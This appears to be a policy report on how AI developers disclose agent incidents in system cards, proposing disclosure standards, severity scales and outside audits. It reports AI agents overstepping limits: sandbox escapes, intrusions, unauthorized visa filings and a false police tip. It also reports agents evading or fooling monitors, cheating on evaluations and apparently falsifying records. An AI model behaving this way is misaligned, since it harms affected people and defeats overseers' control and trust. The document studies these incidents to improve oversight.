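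The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Because it covers several developers, it could show whether companies that disclosed little had fewer incidents or just reported fewer of them. Whether the public learns this depends on what the commission publishes.

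### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls".

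Better internal controls could help developers detect incidents, but developers might still not disclose them to the public. A signatory to a voluntary accord would face no legal penalty for keeping an incident to itself. Members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, so the states' reporting requirements may be challenged before the first New York and Illinois reports arrive.

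## Standards that would make incident disclosure reliable

The law leaves it almost entirely to developers to decide what system cards say about incidents. Readers can therefore rely on a card only if the developer has followed rules that readers can see. The cases from 2026 suggest eight such rules.

- The developer publishes its criteria for including an incident before the events happen. OpenAI had none in force when it released the GPT-6 Astra card, so nobody could show that the Medicare access belonged there.
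- It states what it searched, how, and up to which date. Readers of the Claude Opus 4.6 card couldn't tell whether anyone had looked for intrusions like the one in January.
- It gives counts together with the number of runs or sessions behind them. A rate of "fewer than 0.01%" fits one event or thousands.
- It identifies the checkpoint and the safeguards in use. The phrase "earlier versions" in the Mythos Preview card left readers unsure how close the misbehaving models were to the released one.
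- It rates severity on a scale that other developers also use. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own adjectives.
- It states explicitly when it found nothing that qualified. In August, Google's silence looked the same as a clean record.
- It adds a dated note to the card when it learns of something later. Anthropic found the January intrusion about six months after publishing the card.
- It lets outsiders check the account, with access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about whether agents falsified their records, and readers can't settle the matter.

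### Making the rules precise

A criterion for disclosing incidents is precise enough if two people applying it to the same log would pick the same incidents. Anthropic's stated aim, to report incidents that reveal something about a model's behaviour, fails that test because almost any incident reveals something. A usable criterion also has to settle questions on which people counting honestly could differ, such as whether to include blocked attempts.

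The meaning of a search result depends on the criterion used. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, reported that the company's wide scan had found nothing else as severe as the four known intrusions. A month later, Anthropic disclosed a batch of less severe incidents. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes one in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's September statement could still be true, but it did not mean that nothing else had happened.

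Developers that report incident rates need to describe the work the denominator covers as well as give its size. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents evading a monitor in 1.9% of the sessions it examined. The study warns against using its results to rank models, because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Rates from two developers are just as hard to compare unless both describe the kind of work their models were doing.

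Which checkpoints a disclosure covers matters because developers choose which one to release. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* infers from one system card that the developer ran the same tests on many checkpoints, used the results to steer training, and released a checkpoint once enough tests passed. If so, the released model was bound to look good on those tests. Real incidents involving earlier checkpoints may then be better evidence about the training method than the final scores. A developer that reports only on the final checkpoint omits those incidents.

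METR has already built something close to a shared severity scale. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and scores each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scores have four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted people who were actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. Developers could apply these tiers more consistently than words such as "severe" or "limited".

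The scale leaves out damage, however, so an agent that read a stranger's files and one that deleted them could score the same. It would need a separate rating for actual and possible consequences. Developers also shouldn't have a model rate incidents from its own system card, as METR did when it used Claude Opus 4.7 to place incidents within each tier. Seven of those incidents came from that model's card.

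METR found incidents harder to grade when public accounts gave little detail. Of the 24 incidents it took from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. That split probably reflects how much detail each developer publishes more than how often its models misbehave.

### What outside verification should include

Developers can call very different arrangements an independent review. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single document, the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can check whether Anthropic's argument is coherent, but they can't uncover an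 incident that Anthropic left out of the document.

METR had much more access for an earlier pilot. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their chains of thought, and on private information about monitoring. None of the four could veto the public report. But until a company approved the release of its information, METR let it withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

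Working inside a company can produce evidence that no document review would. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. When a system card reports a clean monitoring record, readers need this kind of information to judge how much to trust it.

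According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could not run the main model or analyse its training data during its own six-day inquiry at OpenAI.

A less demanding option is for developers to answer a checklist from an outside evaluator. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR before releasing GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that the answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. A checklist depends on the company answering honestly, but it requires someone there to commit to the answers.

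A system card that mentions a review should say who chose the transcripts, whether the reviewers could search for more, whom they could question, and whether the developer could cut or block their findings. Readers can then tell whether the reviewers checked the developer's facts or only its reasoning.

Some outside checks need no permission. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) use public material to look for real cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Like the search that found the German wiki, this approach works only for behaviour that leaves a public trace.

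### The Hazard-Aware System Card

The most detailed proposal for a new kind of card comes from Red Hat, a software company. Sidhpurwala and colleagues designed the Hazard-Aware System Card for developers to update with every version of a product. It has three essential parts. A blueprint describes the system's components, models and intended use. A hazard analysis lists possible harms the developer found before release, how likely each is, and the safeguards against it. An incident response section lists the security and safety problems the developer has fixed in the current version.

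Each safety problem gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0142, combining the initials of "AI Safety Hazard", the year of discovery and a running number. This follows the CVE system, in which every publicly known software flaw has a number that vendors, customers and researchers all use.

The proposal gives an invented example in which users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team confirms the problem and assigns it a hazard number, and engineers tighten a filter and the chatbot's instructions. The developer then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with a changelog entry that lists the date, the hazard number, the change and the affected parts of the system.

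Identifiers would help when details of an incident are spread over several documents. If the flaw in the partner's sandbox had a number, Anthropic could cite it in the cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in a risk report and in any notice to a regulator, and readers would know that all four documents concerned the same flaw.

However, one hazard number could cover a single incident or a thousand, and the example gives no count. The changelog's link to the incident report is internal, so outside readers learn what the engineers fixed but not what happened to users. The incident section also covers only problems that the developer has fixed. This works for a flaw in a filter, but a tendency to pursue tasks recklessly may persist through several models and never be listed.

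Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let developers assign the numbers themselves until a central body exists, and they admit that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion. This arrangement also lets developers decide whether a hazard exists.

One proposal would have software generate most of the system card while the developer builds the product. A customer's software could then read the card and block the installation of a system with, for example, an unaddressed hazard. Automation is well suited to recording version numbers and test results. Deciding whether a model crossed a boundary usually takes judgement, so people would still need to write that part.

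### Reporting schemes and the comparison with aviation

Other proposals concern reports to an authority. Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting scheme into seven choices:

- whether it aims at learning or at punishment;
- who reports, and to whom;
- which types of incident it covers;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
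- what the recipient does with the report.

Their preferred model for voluntary reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, handed the scheme to NASA, which has no regulatory power over them. Aviation staff can therefore report a mistake without writing to the agency that could penalise them, and NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. A separate body without regulatory power, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws the same comparison because formal systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators study single cases and patterns.

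Aviation has also come close to measuring how complete its incident reporting is. In the full version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the regulator. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. AI incident reporting should likewise draw on everyone who might know part of what happened. In 2026 that would have included the contractor Irregular, the staff of the PyPI registry and the moderator who deleted the agents' posts from the German wiki.

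The comparison with aviation fails in three ways. A bird strike can leave evidence that pilots, mechanics and airport staff all see, whereas a sandbox escape may leave only an entry in the developer's logs. Pilots usually know that something went wrong, but Anthropic's staff did not know about the January intrusion until they went through the transcripts. A voluntary scheme can't collect reports of events that nobody has noticed. Anonymity is also harder to provide, because there are thousands of pilots who might have filed a given report but only a handful of companies that develop frontier models.

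Arnold and Llerena focus on what should trigger a report. They object that current state laws require developers to establish deception or increased catastrophic risk before they must report, although officials often need the report to find out whether either occurred. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal a safety or security failure. Model theft and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed, and the Hugging Face intrusion would easily qualify.

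If a full report would interfere with containing the damage, a developer could send a simple notice and supply the rest later. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to revise the list, partly so that it can drop types of event that have become well understood. Most of this information would go to officials. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to publish some of it, but readers of system cards would benefit only when an agency chose to publish it.

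### Reports on a schedule

Developers publish system cards when they are under the most pressure to finish. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that the focus on pre-release testing was misplaced, because a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The 2026 intrusions during internal tests support that view. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR also argued that periodic reports remove the incentive to rush an assessment before a launch.

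METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for regular assessments of whole companies. A pilot with four developers covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR later called this approach much more promising for judging misalignment than assessing one model at release, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

A company-wide report can cover models that never get a card and failures of supervision that are not specific to one model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on its coverage dates, redactions, unreleased models and tests of its monitoring. The headings in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) show that Anthropic also disclosed an instance in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. A developer could easily consider such a lapse outside the scope of a card about one model.

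GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers test whether their models follow their model specs, the documents that describe how the models should behave. Developers would publish the results in the system card and keep publishing results after release. They could disclose incidents in the same way.

Publishing on a schedule delays disclosure. An incident on the first day of a quarter could go unpublished for more than three months, and a customer choosing a new model in the meantime would not know about it. Cards therefore still need to cover incidents up to their own cut-off dates, and urgent cases need separate notices. There must also be no gap between the periods that cards and periodic reports cover. If a card covers events up to 1 September and the next periodic report starts on 1 October, neither will include incidents from September.

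### What developers and officials have announced

Anthropic's September assessment comes closest to these proposals. In it, the company announced that it was establishing a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour beyond its system cards, "with clear criteria for what we report and when we report it". It had also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

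The report that Anthropic published on 9 October could be an early product of this process, but the link is unclear. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes previously undisclosed incidents that Anthropic sorted into four types, including submitting forms without permission and getting around limits on access to public data. In one incident, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic told the police almost three months later, in the week of the report, and they called the delay unacceptable. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about two weeks before it published them. Most of the delay in the police case therefore came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and faster publication would not have helped much.

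Sorting incidents by type suits a regular series of reports, but readers can't judge what a report leaves out without the criteria that Anthropic promised.

OpenAI's September framework goes further on timing by setting fixed deadlines for all but complex cases. Google took part in METR's pilot, but its explanation for not disclosing the Gemini intrusions implies that it decides what to disclose based on harm.

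US officials have started to ask for reports too. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for flagging incidents to the federal government. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. A federal process could cover incidents that state laws don't. But if only officials see the reports, system cards could remain as incomplete as they are now.

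### The requirements applied to one incident

Anthropic's September card describes a flaw in a partner's sandbox that let Fable 5.1 read files it should not have been able to reach. This account is a useful test case because it is better than most. The table compares it with the eight requirements.

| Requirement | What a reader learns | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Anthropic aims to report incidents that reveal something about the model's behaviour | A threshold that explains why this case qualified and two "less concerning" observations got no description |
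| Search | The partner went back through its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same | How many records, from which period, and whether other partners checked their own sandboxes |
| Count and denominator | One case in thousands of trials | The exact number of trials, and any figures for Fable 5 |
| Checkpoint and safeguards | Isolated cases involved the final version and a near-final one | Which version was responsible for the detailed case, and which safeguards were on |
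| Severity | Low, with four reasons; a "borderline" case according to the partner | A shared scale, and a separate rating for what the flaw could have allowed |
| Nothing found | Opus 5 took the test only after the fix, so its result is not evidence either way | A statement on whether similar tests had turned up anything |
| Dates and updates | The partner fixed the flaw after finding the earlier case | Dates for the event, its discovery and the fix |
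| Outside verification | An outside partner caught the incident | The partner's name, and any account in its own words |

The missing number of trials matters because the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.24% for 2,000 trials and 0.05% for 9,000.

The incident would rate low for deception on METR's scale because the models did not try to hide what they had done. It would probably rate higher for overreach because the models had to get past a security barrier to read the files. The single word "low" does not show this difference, although a careful reader can infer it from Anthropic's four reasons.

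Filling the gaps would take only a few sentences. For example, Anthropic could have written (the figures here are invented) that the partner ran 4,200 trials of the final checkpoint between 3 and 14 August, with no cyber safeguards, and found one case on 17 August. It could have added that the partner then searched all 11,000 earlier trials, found two more cases by Fable 5, and fixed the flaw on 20 August. Anthropic could also add the two Fable 5 cases to the June card as a dated note. None of these details would help an attacker, because the partner had already fixed the flaw.

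### Objections and answers

#### Cost

Most of the requirements should cost developers little, because they concern facts that a developer already has, such as the date, the checkpoint and the number of runs. Sidhpurwala and colleagues' automation could fill in many of them. Searching and outside verification cost more, but lawmakers can limit these heavier duties to large companies, as the state laws already do for some of their requirements.

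#### Security

Attackers could learn from a detailed account of an incident. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend publishing a system's design, evaluation methods and general hazards, while restricting precise attack routes and filter settings to trusted recipients. Their software could produce an internal and a public version of the card from the same data. The internal version could serve as a confidential annex for a regulator or auditor, provided the public card discloses that the annex exists and who has read it.

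They support this with the history of open-source software, where they think public scrutiny led people to find and fix flaws faster. The analogy is weaker for models. Engineers can often fix a software flaw within days, but a model's harmful behavior may last until the next round of training, so disclosed details about it can stay dangerous for longer.

Outside reviewers can also be a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen credentials from it and used them for three weeks to consume model credits worth about $600,000. METR failed to notice partly because its own evaluations use so much computation that heavy use looked normal. The attacker used only publicly available models, but a similar theft from a reviewer with access to unreleased models could be far worse. Reviewers can reduce the danger by reading sensitive material at the developer's offices,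 as METR did at OpenAI. METR accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security. In its January 2025 post, it asked companies to disclose their policies for managing risk rather than everything about their models. It also asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could trust that companies followed those policies.

#### Volume

Complete disclosure could make serious incidents hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. METR, for example, found more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated on its evaluations, but its catalogue listed only the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. That selection is sensible for a catalogue, but readers can't use those 18 to calculate how often models cheated.

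A developer can report the number of events in each severity tier, with denominators, and write full accounts only for the upper tiers. It should still describe a few typical minor cases so that readers can see how it separated minor events from serious ones.

#### Weaker incentives to search

The most serious objection is that disclosure rules could discourage developers from looking for incidents, because a company that must publish whatever it finds, and expects publication to hurt it, can protect itself by looking less. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that tie reporting to risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that nobody suffers for uncovering a problem. Anonymous, combined reports don't help readers compare developers, so they suit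 minor incidents better than break-ins.

The details of a minimum search duty matter because serious incidents are so rare. Suppose a rule had required Anthropic to review a random 5% of the 141,006 test runs in its July search, six of which contained intrusions. The chance that the sample would include at least one of the six is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

so the company would probably have complied with the rule and found nothing. It would have needed to review about 39% of the runs for a 95% chance of including one.

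A better rule would require developers to automatically scan every run in the riskiest tests for signs of contact with outside systems, then closely review the flagged runs, much like Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. The rule could also require developers to plant known cases and publish the share the scan caught, since otherwise a company could comply with a scan that detects almost nothing. A developer that skipped the search would then break the rule even if there was nothing to find.
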